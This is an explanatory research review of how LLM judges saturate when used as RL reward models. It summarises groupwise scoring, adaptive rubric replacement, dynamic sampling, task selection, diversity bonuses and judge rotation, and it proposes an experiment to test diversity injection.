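The most direct evidence for comparative scoring comes from Yang and colleagues' GRRM, a groupwise judge for machine translation. It reads the source text and up to four translations in one prompt, writes a comparison, ranks the translations and gives each a score that has to match the ranking. This takes one call per group, whereas comparing every pair takes six calls for four translations and 28 for eight.

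Groupwise prompting reduced saturation even in judges without special training. The table gives the range of saturation rates across seven test sets and the average ranking accuracy on the six sets that did not use Gemini's own labels.

| Judge | Saturation rate, pointwise | Saturation rate, groupwise | Accuracy, pointwise | Accuracy, groupwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.24–64.02% | 22.04–39.63% | 56.17% | 70.11% |
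| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.58–47.41% | 3.41–13.12% | 51.69% | 67.73% |

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge orders the same way as the reference, and a tie is correct only if the reference also has a tie. The largest gains came on a challenge set of idioms, slang and technical terms, where the judge had to score an expert's translation above a model's. Gemini's accuracy on this set rose from 51.26% with pointwise scoring to 88.89%. Every tie on this set counts as an error, so the low pointwise figure doesn't necessarily mean that Gemini often preferred the worse translation. The other test groups always included the best and worst translations, so answers from a single policy would probably be harder to separate.

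Yang and colleagues wanted a judge small enough to use in training, so they started from Qwen2.5 7B. They had Gemini compare the translations in about 18,800 Chinese–English groups and trained the small model to reproduce its analyses. Reinforcement learning then improved the ranking with this reward:

reward = C × (share of pairs ranked correctly + accuracy of the score gaps)

*C* is 1 if the scores match the written ranking and 0 if they contradict it. The gap between two scores gets full credit if it equals the gap in the reference, 0.6 if it is off by one point and 0.2 if it is off by two. Another model produced the labels, whereas in Meta-Rewarding the model compared its own judgments and the scores drifted upward.

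On ordinary texts, the trained judge, GRRM, reached an average accuracy of 64.38%, compared with 48.56% for a pointwise judge trained in a similar way. A Bradley–Terry reward model came close, with 62.11%. It also scores one translation at a time, but it learns from pairs to give the preferred answer a higher score, and its scores are not limited to whole numbers. Seeing the answers side by side therefore explains only part of GRRM's advantage there. On the challenge set, GRRM's lead over the Bradley–Terry model was wider, at 73.93% against 58.84%.

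### What the groupwise judge did in training

Yang and colleagues used each judge to train a translation policy with GRPO. The average reward rose quickly to near its ceiling with the pointwise judge, but with GRRM it rose gradually and kept fluctuating below the ceiling. These curves are consistent with the pointwise judge having saturated, but they are weak evidence on their own, because a judge that scores answers relative to one another is less likely to give them all top marks, even when they are all good.

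The quality of the translations is better evidence. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, scored them from 0 to 100 with a human translation for reference.

| Source of the reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 85.50 | 76.80 | 65.71 |
| Pointwise judge | 89.01 | 45.54 | 8.15 |
| Bradley–Terry model | 88.86 | 76.99 | 64.93 |
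| BLEURT, an older translation metric | 88.21 | 85.52 | 82.00 |
| GRRM | 89.85 | 87.91 | 83.86 |

The policies trained with the pointwise judge and the Bradley–Terry model often wrote English when the task called for another language. The pointwise judge rewarded this mistake enough to ruin the policy. For translation into English, where the mistake could not occur, all the rewards gave similar results, and GRRM led the pointwise judge by less than one point.

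Tied scores alone therefore do not explain the collapse, because the Bradley–Terry model, which could give every translation a different score, also failed to prevent the error. All three learned judges had trained only on Chinese and English, and two of them failed on other languages while GRRM did not. A translation in the wrong language may be easier to notice beside one in the right language.

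GRRM scores have no fixed scale, so comparing them over time requires care. Suppose four early translations get scores of 8, 6, 5 and 3, and four much better ones get the same scores a thousand steps later. Each set may be in the right order, but the average reward shows no progress. The average can also rise while quality stays the same, if the judge starts giving higher scores to similar translations. A team that trains with groupwise scores needs a separate measure of absolute quality, such as human labels or a fixed reference answer placed in every group.

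### Is a forced choice only noise?

Comparative judges produce fewer ties, but they might do so by picking winners between answers that don't really differ in quality. Yagubyan makes this objection in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, where two OpenAI judges often picked a winner even though their own scores for the two answers were, on average, less than half a point apart.

Each judge compared the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times, with the order of the answers randomized. The flip rate, the share of runs that differed from the most common verdict, averaged 13.6%. For each judge, it exceeded 20% on eight pairs. It reached 56% on one pair, where the verdicts were split among the two answers and a tie.

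Coin tosses would have given an average flip rate of about 44%, so most of the judges' choices were repeatable, even where the scores barely differed. Repeatable choices can still be wrong, though, and the two judges disagreed on the winner, or on whether there was one, for 7 of the 29 pairs. In a smaller test, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases. The experiment had no human labels to show which verdicts were right, and it deliberately used pairs of similarly good answers.

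Landesberg's experiment did have reference labels. When GPT-5 was forced to choose between answers it had tied in pointwise scoring, its accuracy was 78.5%, far above chance. Accuracy ranged from 66.3% for pairs with small differences in quality to 94.1% for pairs with large ones. Forced choices are therefore informative, but less so when the answers are close in quality, which is also where they replace the most ties.

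Even an informative comparison may not improve the final decision. In a stricter test with four answers per prompt, Landesberg had each judge either score the answers singly or compare all six pairs. Recovery measured the gain over a random pick as a share of the gain from always picking the best answer. With single scores, recovery was 26.2% for GPT-4.1-mini and 79.8% for GPT-5. With comparisons, it fell to 12.3% and 68.6%, and the judges used more than twice as many tokens. The test covered only 100 prompts for GPT-4.1-mini and 40 for GPT-5, but it shows why a team should test a judge on the exact decision it needs the judge to make.

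Forced ranking also adds noise to GRPO training when answers are equally good. Equal scores for eight such answers would produce no update, but a judge that always ranks them produces a full-size update in a random direction. GRRM can avoid some of this noise because it may declare ties, and its training rewarded it for doing so when the reference scores were equal.

### Replacing criteria that every answer meets

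Another repair is to change the judge's criteria. Suppose a rubric for film scripts gives two points for including all the requested characters. Early in training, some scripts leave a character out, so the criterion separates them from the scripts that don't. Once every script includes all the characters, every script gets the two points, and the criterion no longer affects how they compare.

Dropping such a criterion does not help by itself. If the total score is a simple sum, GRPO's normalization makes the advantages the same with or without the criterion. Dropping it saves some judging effort but also removes the penalty if the policy starts leaving characters out again. Improving discrimination requires adding a new criterion or changing the weights of the others.

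*DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, removes the criteria on which all the answers in a group got the same score after each group is graded, and it keeps adding new criteria during training. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes a related method, OnlineRubrics, in which a strong language model compares pairs of answers at every step and turns their differences into new criteria.

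One group of eight answers is weak evidence for retiring a criterion, since all eight may meet it by chance. *ARBOR* (2026), a method for training search agents, counts how many times in a row a criterion has produced almost no variance. *EvoRubric* (2026), a separate method with a similar name, adds new criteria but keeps the original ones permanently, so the policy still scores lower if it forgets the basics. *MetaRubric* (2026) instead shifts weight towards groups of criteria that the policy fails more often.

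Selecting criteria by variance alone has the same weakness as judging a judge by its spread. A criterion such as "uses headings" may divide the answers evenly and say nothing about their quality. *SERPO* (2026) therefore multiplies two numbers:

usefulness = score variance × agreement with the order of stronger and weaker answers

If variance runs from 0 to 1, a criterion with a variance of 1 but an agreement of 0.1 gets 0.1, while one with a variance of 0.4 and an agreement of 0.8 gets 0.32. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) applies a similar test to problems with known solutions, counting a criterion as valid only if its scores vary and correlate with whether the final answer is correct.

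### A test of selective replacement

In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of changing a rubric during training. They trained Qwen3 4B to write video scripts. Another Qwen model judged the scripts, using a separate rubric for each request. Their method replaces a criterion only if every current script gets full marks on it. If every script gets zero, the criterion stays, because it describes something the policy still has to learn. DR Tulu's rule would remove both kinds of criteria.

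When a criterion becomes eligible for replacement, GPT-5.4 compares the current scripts and writes a new criterion based on a difference that the rest of the rubric doesn't capture. The judge scores the same scripts on the new criterion, and the new total immediately becomes the reward. The other criteria, their scores and the maximum total stay the same.

The researchers tried replacements that rewarded a desired quality, replacements that penalized a flaw seen in the scripts, and a mixture of the two. They also adapted DR Tulu's method to the task. GPT-5.4 scored the final scripts for 596 new requests on 12 fixed measures, and the table shows the combined score from 0 to 100.

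| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.66 |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 71.98 |
| DR Tulu's method, adapted | 70.37 |
| Replacement by desired qualities | 73.96 |
| Replacement by a mixture | 74.63 |
| Replacement by observed flaws | 75.80 |

Replacing saturated criteria with criteria based on observed flaws raised the result by 3.82 points over the fixed rubric. It also restored variation in scores most often, perhaps because a flaw found in only some scripts separates them from the start. The new criteria continued to distinguish later scripts, and the policy still met most of the earlier requirements.

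The adapted version of DR Tulu's method scored below the fixed rubric, so changing the criteria regularly is not enough. Tian and colleagues argue that methods that do this can discard criteria that still work. The comparison is not neutral, since they adapted the rival method themselves and DR Tulu's task was research reports rather than scripts. GPT-5.4 also wrote the replacement criteria and graded the final scripts. However, people who compared scripts without knowing their origin also preferred the new method's output.

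### Is the rubric at fault, or are the answers alike?

Equal scores within a group do not always call for a new criterion, because the answers may be nearly identical. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one Qwen3 8B model both to answer prompts and to write rubrics, switching between the two on a fixed schedule that ignored this distinction. The share of dead groups was 32% after 200 steps, stayed between 27% and 29% from step 400 to step 800, and then rose to 44% by step 1,000, so regularly training the rubric writer had not kept the scores distinct.

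Their alternative checks every group of answers whose scores have a low standard deviation or a high tie rate. It measures how many three-word sequences the answers share and uses another model's representations to measure how far apart they are in meaning. If the answers are alike on both measures, the program skips the group. If they differ, it treats the rubric as having failed and saves two of the answers for training the rubric writer. That training starts when too many recent groups have high scores that vary little, and stops when the rubrics no longer improve.

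A new rubric earns its reward by separating the two saved answers:

reward = new score gap / max(|old score gap|, 0.05), limited to between −1 and 1

The gap is positive if the new rubric ranks the two answers in the same order as the old one. If the old rubric gave them the same score, a fixed rule decides which counts as better, and the new rubric gets full marks for any gap of at least 0.05 in that direction, even if the choice was wrong. For exact ties, the method therefore rewards spread without evidence about the right order.

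The method still beat the best fixed schedule on all eight tasks, and its rubrics picked the preferred answer more accurately in two public sets of labelled pairs. Chen and colleagues therefore have evidence of better ranking as well as wider spread, although the labelled pairs did not come from the saved groups with exact ties.

### Rewriting the rubric by hand

Teams often respond to a lenient judge by rewording its instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports six rounds of rewording for a judge that rated the quality of 54 code directories from 1 to 5. After each round, the researcher compared the judge's ratings with reference scores.

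| Round | Change | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 of 54 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Lower maximum score for code with memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Lower maximum score for another kind of leak | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score instead of after it | 28 | 0.57 |

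Four rounds of changes to the judge's instructions barely helped. The best result came from keeping the rubric the same but having the judge write its explanation before its score. Even that gained only three directories over the original rubric, and engineers had scored just 15 of the 54 directories. A model tuned to match the engineers had scored the rest.

This result is compatible with the finding that reasoning can hurt a judge, because reasoning mainly removes information that a program would otherwise get from the probabilities of the possible scores. The code judge's score was the number it wrote, so it didn't use those probabilities. GPT-4o also did slightly better with reasoning when Wang and colleagues used its most probable score.

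Exact matches and average error are also poor measures of whether scores have spread out. In an early version of the project, an automatic optimizer replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning ratings in the required format, and the software silently recorded a 3 for every quality of every directory. The average error improved from 0.96 to 0.92, because a constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the original judge's many 4s and 5s. The program selected the broken prompt as the best, although its scores no longer distinguished between directories.

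## Do more diverse tasks, answers or judges restore it?

Diversity can be added to the tasks, the policy's answers or the panel of judges. More varied tasks and answers give a judge more differences to detect, but do not make it better at detecting them. Most of the relevant experiments used exact answers or majority votes as the reward, so their findings only partly carry over to an LLM judge.

### Replacing dead groups

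The simplest approach is to discard groups of answers that all got the same score and draw new tasks. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this dynamic sampling in *DAPO*. The policy writes 16 answers to each mathematics problem, and a program checks the final results. The system drops every problem whose answers are all right or all wrong, then draws more until it has 512 problems with both right and wrong answers.

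The researchers added their techniques to GRPO one at a time. Dynamic sampling, added last, produced the largest gain, raising a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. The model also needed fewer training steps, which made up for the extra answers it had to write.

Dynamic sampling looks worse in comparisons that count the discarded answers. In a test with small Qwen3 models, *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that it ended 1.8 percentage points below ordinary GRPO when both had generated the same number of tokens. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, and dynamic sampling held back further improvement after that. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that very hard problems rarely produce a mixed group, so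 the filter keeps discarding them. Its method samples more answers to hard problems instead.

Dynamic sampling can do harm with an LLM judge because it keeps any group whose scores differ, even if the difference is noise. With the judge that randomly takes a point off 5% of equally good answers, the whole batch would consist of groups whose scores differ only by chance. The policy would also have to generate about three times as many answers to fill the batch, because about two-thirds of the groups have identical scores and are discarded.

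### Choosing tasks that will split the answers

Some methods try to pick suitable tasks before the policy answers them. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, present Aperture, which predicts which problems will produce mixed groups later in training. It first trains the model briefly on 512 problems. The original model and the briefly trained one then make four attempts at every problem in the pool, which gives an estimated success rate before (p₀) and after (p₁) the trial run. For groups of *G* answers, a problem's score is

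score = [1 − p₁^G − (1 − p₁)^G] × [(1 − p₀)^G − (1 − p₁)^G]

or zero if the success rate did not rise. The first bracket is the probability of a mixed group after the trial run. The second is the drop in the probability that every answer is wrong.

With groups of eight, a problem whose success rate rises from 5% to 20% scores 0.41. One whose rate rises from 55% to 92% scores only 0.001, because the policy will soon get it right every time. The main training run then samples high-scoring problems more often, but still samples uniformly a quarter of the time.

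On Qwen3 1.7B, Aperture raised the share of mixed groups from 45.8% to 60.7% and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 37.7% to 39.5%. Adding dynamic sampling raised accuracy to 40.1%. The preparation required 14.7% as many answers as the main run, but the model matched the ordinary run's best accuracy after 68.5% of training, so the method still saved some computation. It did not help on an easy set of problems, where accuracy went from 74.2% to 73.9%.

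The share of mixed groups is a poor target in itself. In one variant, Ellison and colleagues removed the uniform part of the sampling. The share rose further, to 63.1%, but accuracy fell to 38.9%.

Aperture's rewards came from exact matches. A pass-or-fail judge could supply the success rates instead, but the method would then predict where that judge's verdicts will differ, whether or not they are correct.

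*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method for tasks such as revising scientific papers. It also selects tasks by variance, but it uses the variance of token probabilities rather than judge scores. For each task, the model writes several chains of reasoning, and a program measures how probable each chain makes every token of a reference answer. If the probabilities hardly change from one chain to the next, the task gives little basis for comparing the chains. The filter takes the 10% of tokens whose probabilities vary most, averages their standard deviations and keeps the tasks with the highest averages, plus a few hard ones. It runs once, before training.

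The filter kept between 12.5% and 18% of three large data sets, and 200 of 330 tasks in a smaller set of legal contracts. Results improved on all four. Revised paragraphs beat the original model's in 63.7% of comparisons with the filter and 61.6% without it, and the score for contract review rose from 80.8 to 84.5. Training on a small, well-chosen set of tasks can therefore work better than training on a large unfiltered one. The experiment doesn't show that filtering by judge scores would select the same tasks, because a judge may give equal scores for reasons unrelated to the task.

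### More mixed groups, but not always more learning

Singh and colleagues tested task selection as part of a project with 1,668 training runs on six small models. At each step, a simple predictor used the policy's internal activations to estimate its success rate on each of 24 candidate problems. The policy trained on the six problems with estimates closest to 50% and two others chosen at random, generating eight answers to each. The researchers compared this with ordinary GRPO after both had generated the same number of tokens.

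In every setting with the standard learning rate, selection raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points. Accuracy rose in only some of these settings, and not in the ones where the share rose most. The candidates' average predicted success rate was a better guide to where accuracy would rise.

| Model and problem difficulty | Average predicted success | Change in accuracy, points | 95% interval |
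|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, level 5 (hardest) | 39% | +1.1 | 0.2 to 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, levels 3–5 | 40% | +0.8 | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, levels 3–5 | 42% | +1.7 | 1.2 to 2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, levels 3–5 | 42% | +0.4 | −0.1 to 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, levels 3–5 | 68% | −0.4 | −1.0 to 0.2 |

Choosing problems that the policy solves about 50% of the time moves training towards easier problems if the policy fails most of the candidates, and towards harder ones if it solves most of them. Both shifts add mixed groups, but only the shift towards easier problems raised accuracy. This pattern correctly predicted five of six preregistered results, with the smaller Llama model as the exception.

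In the most direct test, Singh and colleagues used the same models and pool of problems but selected problems with a predicted success rate near 25% instead of 50%. Final accuracy was 2.8 points lower on Qwen3 0.6B and 1.0 point lower on Qwen2.5 1.5B. A group with both right and wrong answers guarantees that the policy's weights change, but the change may not help on new problems.

Much of the gain was also just faster learning. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the lead over ordinary GRPO peaked at 2.6 points early in training and shrank to 0.8 by the end. On Qwen3 0.6B, ordinary GRPO with twice the learning rate did as well as selection.

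The Aperture results fit the same rule. The model failed most of the training problems at first, and the method stopped helping when the problems were easy.

In these experiments a program checked the answers, so the differences in reward were mostly real. With a saturated judge, the reward differences in some of the extra mixed groups would be only noise. The judge would also pass nearly everything, so the predicted success rate would be far above 50%, where selection did not help even with exact rewards.

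### Writing new tasks

When a model has little left to learn from a fixed set of tasks, a language model can write new ones. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) introduces eva, a method that does this throughout training. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. For DPO, eva measures the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Prompts with large gaps are more likely to be useful, so eva samples them more often and has a language model write harder or broader variations of them.

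The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B this way and tested it on Arena-Hard. Eva raised the win rate from 51.6% to 60.1% with DPO, and from 52.6% to 62.4% with RLOO.

This evidence is closer to LLM judging than the mathematics experiments, because the scores came from a learned reward model, ArmoRM. But Ye and colleagues treat those scores as correct. If the judge were saturated, most prompts would have a score gap of zero, and many of the others would have a gap only because the judge had marked an answer down by chance. The method would then write more tasks similar to those with gaps.

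New tasks can also be less diverse than they look. In R-Zero, a self-play method, one model writes mathematics problems and another solves them. The writer's reward is highest when half of the solver's attempts agree on an answer, and a penalty lowers it when the problem's wording resembles that of others in the same batch. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that this penalty shrank during training while the problems became more repetitive. The writer reused ideas from earlier rounds and wrote problems with different stories that needed the same mathematics, such as one about chickens and rabbits and another about cars and wheels.

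The R-Diverse method has a language model turn each problem into a short program that leaves out the names and story. It then penalizes problems whose programs resemble others from the current or earlier rounds. It also mixes old problems into the solver's training, so the comparison with R-Zero does not isolate the effect of diversity. After three rounds with Qwen3 4B, the average mathematics score was 49.07 for R-Zero and 50.68 for R-Diverse. R-Zero typically stopped improving then, while R-Diverse reached 52.59 after five rounds.

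The solver learned from its own majority votes, so these scores are not evidence about a saturated judge. The warning about measuring diversity still applies, though. A hundred essay prompts on different subjects will not separate the policy's answers if the judge applies the same easy criteria to all of them.

### Keeping the answers varied

Even difficult tasks produce equal scores if the policy always gives the same answer. DAPO includes a small change called Clip-Higher to prevent this. GRPO normally limits how far one update can raise a token's probability, often to 1.2 times its old value. A token at 1% can then reach only 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise almost to 100%. Yu and colleagues raised the limit to 1.28 times, which kept the answers more varied and increased accuracy on AIME from 36% to 38%.

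Diverse Preference Optimization (Lanchantin et al., 2025) builds variety into the DPO pairs. From a set of answers to one prompt, it chooses a rare answer with a high score and rejects a common answer with a low score. This increases the contrast within a pair, as does using the initial model's answers as rejected examples. But the method needs a judge that can separate good answers from bad ones, because if every answer gets a 10, it can select pairs only by rarity.

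### Preventing collapse is easier than reversing it

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculated how strong an incentive for variety has to be to prevent collapse in test-time reinforcement learning, a form of majority-vote training. Each answer that agrees with the majority earns a reward of 1, so the most common answer becomes more and more probable until the policy gives hardly any other.

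A bonus for rare answers can counteract this:

reward = majority reward + c × ln(G / N)

*G* is the group size, *N* is the number of answers in the group that agree with the one being scored, and *c* sets the strength of the bonus. If seven of eight answers are the same, each of the seven earns 1 + *c* × ln(8/7), or 1 + 0.13*c*, and the remaining one earns *c* × ln 8, or 2.08*c*. The rare answer gets the higher reward only if *c* exceeds 1 / ln 7, or 0.514. With a weaker bonus, the policy keeps collapsing.

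The threshold is higher if the program adds the bonus after GRPO has divided by the standard deviation. Seven 1s and one 0 have an SD of 0.33, so the division raises the majority's lead from 1 to 3.02. The bonus isn't divided, so *c* has to exceed 3.02 / 1.95, or 1.55.

That figure applies to a policy that has almost collapsed. A policy that still gives varied answers has a larger SD, so dividing by it amplifies the majority's lead less, and a weaker bonus is enough. The table shows the calculated thresholds for *c* when the model can answer freely.

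| Group size | Bonus before the division: prevent or reverse | Bonus after the division: prevent | Bonus after the division: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.514 | 1.375 | 1.554 |
| 16 | 0.369 | 0.938 | 1.526 |
| 32 | 0.291 | 0.705 | 1.674 |
| 64 | 0.241 | 0.565 | 1.946 |

With groups of 64 and a bonus of 1 added after the division, a policy should stay as it started, whether varied or collapsed. Hwang and Hwang describe three regimes of this kind. Every policy collapses below the lower threshold and becomes varied above the upper one, while between them the outcome depends on the starting point. If the program adds the bonus before the division, the two thresholds coincide and the middle regime disappears.

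Delay also matters for other ways of encouraging variety, such as pulling the policy towards giving every answer the same probability. With ten possible answers and a reward for agreeing with another sample, the strength of pull needed to prevent collapse rises from 0.10 when the policy is evenly spread to 0.28 once the leading answer has half of the probability.

These calculations treat one problem at a time and assume that the leading answer's rivals are all equally probable. The experiments used real networks, where training on one problem affects the others. In one experiment, Qwen2.5 1.5B answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and received the bonus after the division. At some bonus strengths, a varied policy stayed varied, but a collapsed one needed a stronger bonus to become varied again.

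A second experiment used 128 mathematics problems, groups of eight and full written solutions. After 200 steps without a bonus, the model had collapsed onto one answer for 66–79% of the problems that counted. Applying the bonus before the division, with *c* set to 0.6, reduced this to at most 1.9% in all six runs. Applying the same bonus after the division had almost no effect, and 62–77% of the problems collapsed. None of these runs started from a collapsed policy, so the experiment tests prevention but not recovery.

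In the runs where the effective bonus prevented collapse, a single attempt was correct only 36.5% of the time, compared with 48.1% without the bonus. But at least one of 32 attempts was correct for 71.0% of problems, compared with 56.1%. When a separate reward model picked the best of 32 attempts, its pick was correct 56.9% of the time with the bonus and 52.6% without it, but 60.3% with the untrained model. The bonus keeps correct answers available but cannot correct a wrong majority, because it treats equally frequent answers alike.

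The bonus may therefore be too weak if a team chose its strength on a varied policy but an alarm turns it on only after variance has fallen. Even a strong enough bonus may work slowly. If all the other answers together have a probability of 0.1%, only 0.8% of groups of eight will contain one, and the bonus has no effect on the remaining groups. It is safer to use a small bonus from the start, or to return to an earlier version of the policy when the alarm goes off.

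The exact thresholds do not carry over to an LLM judge, whose scores would replace the majority reward. A saturated judge creates the opposite danger, that the policy will learn to give unusual answers whether or not they are good. If the judge gives all eight answers a 10, they differ only in their bonuses, and GRPO's division scales those differences up to normal size, however small *c* is. Adding the bonus after the division keeps it small in such groups but makes a collapse harder to reverse.

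### Rotating the judges

Using several judges addresses a different problem, the tendency of some judges to be stricter than others. Zhu and colleagues split each benchmark score into five parts:

score = model's average + task effect + answer effect + judge's offset + remaining noise

More tasks and answers average out the chance effects, but a judge's offset stays the same however many answers it scores. CyclicJudge therefore rotates the judges. The first judge scores the first answer, the second judge scores the next, and so on. Each judge scores equally often, so the offsets cancel out. This takes no more judge calls than using a single judge.

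Apart from the task effect, the variance of the average score is proportional to

random judge for each answer: answer variance + judge variance + noise variance

rotating judges: answer variance + noise variance

For Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to MT-Bench, the first sum is 0.266 + 0.947 + 1.486 = 2.70 and the second is 1.75, which is 35% lower. Across the five models tested, the second sum was 27–40% lower than the first.

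Using several judges also made rankings steadier. With five judge calls per question, a single judge's top model differed from the full panel's in 51% of repeated samples. The rate was 33% with random judges, 27% when all five judges scored the same answer, and 20% with rotation.

Rotation cannot remove errors that all the judges share, because the method uses the full panel's average as its reference. A panel like the one in Zhou's audit, which accepted 55% of wrong answers, would still accept many of them.

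Rotation also doesn't make any judge better at telling answers apart. On MT-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the five models average scores between 7.87 and 8.02, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them between 5.99 and 8.68. Rotation gives both judges equal weight. If one judge can barely separate the models, replacing it will probably help more than averaging its scores with the others.

Zhu and colleagues tested evaluation, not training, and rotating judges could do harm in GRPO. Suppose a judge that always gives a 9 scores half of a group and a judge that always gives a 6 scores the other half. The group's scores now differ, so GRPO has a training signal, but the policy learns only which answers went to the lenient judge. Every judge used for a group should therefore score all of the group's answers. Rotating judges from one prompt to the next avoids this error, but it has little benefit for GRPO, which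 already removes a judge's constant offset by subtracting the group's mean.

### The untested combination

A monitor could track the spread of judge scores and add diverse tasks whenever the spread falls below a threshold. No published experiment appears to have compared this scheme with a control group. The adaptive rubric training of Chen, Jiang and colleagues also responds to low variance, but it changes the rubric instead of the tasks.

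The closest case is a filter that Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) used in *Writing-Zero* to train a model for creative writing. For each prompt, the model writes 16 texts, and the program picks one at random as a reference. A pairwise LLM judge compares the texts with the reference, and each text earns +1 if it wins and −1 otherwise. The program drops the prompt from the batch if the average score is above 0.6 or below −0.6, which happens when at least 13 of the 16 verdicts are the same. This amounts to requiring a variance of at least 0.64, because the variance of these scores is 1 minus the square of their average.

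The trained model scored 3.84 on the company's writing test, compared with 2.83 for a model trained with a pointwise reward model. The comparison does not isolate the filter's effect, because the two runs also used different judges and training algorithms. The filter also drops prompts without searching for more diverse ones.

Jia and colleagues used a related filter while training the judge, dropping pairs of texts that the judge always or never ranked correctly. Late in training, the filter discarded more than 95% of the pairs. The judge then had to rank at least 20 pairs for each one kept, and they had to stop early. An alarm that repeatedly triggers requests for replacement tasks could run into the same problem.

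A direct test of the combined scheme could use programming problems, with an LLM judge supplying the reward and hidden automatic tests as the anchor. The researchers would cause low variance in half of the runs by making the judge raise most scores to the maximum, and in the other half by keeping a judge that discriminates well but training on a narrow set of easy problems. Each half would have the same five arms.

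| Arm | What happens |
|---|---|
| Control | Training continues unchanged after the alarm |
| Diverse tasks | The alarm adds varied and harder problems |
| Ordinary tasks | The alarm adds as many new problems of the old kind |
| Scheduled tasks | The program adds the diverse problems at fixed times and ignores the alarm |
| New judge | The alarm brings in a judge that passes the probes |

All arms would get the same total computation, including that used for discarded answers and judge calls. The main result would be the share of new problems whose answers pass the hidden tests, with the judge's accuracy on fixed probes as a second measure. Higher score variance could not count as a success, because the intervention is meant to raise it.

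If diversity injection works only when the judge is sound, the diverse tasks should beat the control in the runs with easy problems but not in the runs with the damaged judge. Comparing the diverse tasks with ordinary tasks would show whether diversity matters or any new material would work as well. Comparing them with scheduled tasks would show whether the alarm helps.

The results of Singh and colleagues suggest how many runs this would take. Their interval for Qwen2.5 1.5B, from 60 pairs of runs, implies that the differences within pairs had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. At that level, an experiment would need about 17 pairs per comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, and about 60 to have the same chance of detecting a half-point difference. A separate experiment with essays would need hidden human labels in place of the automatic tests.
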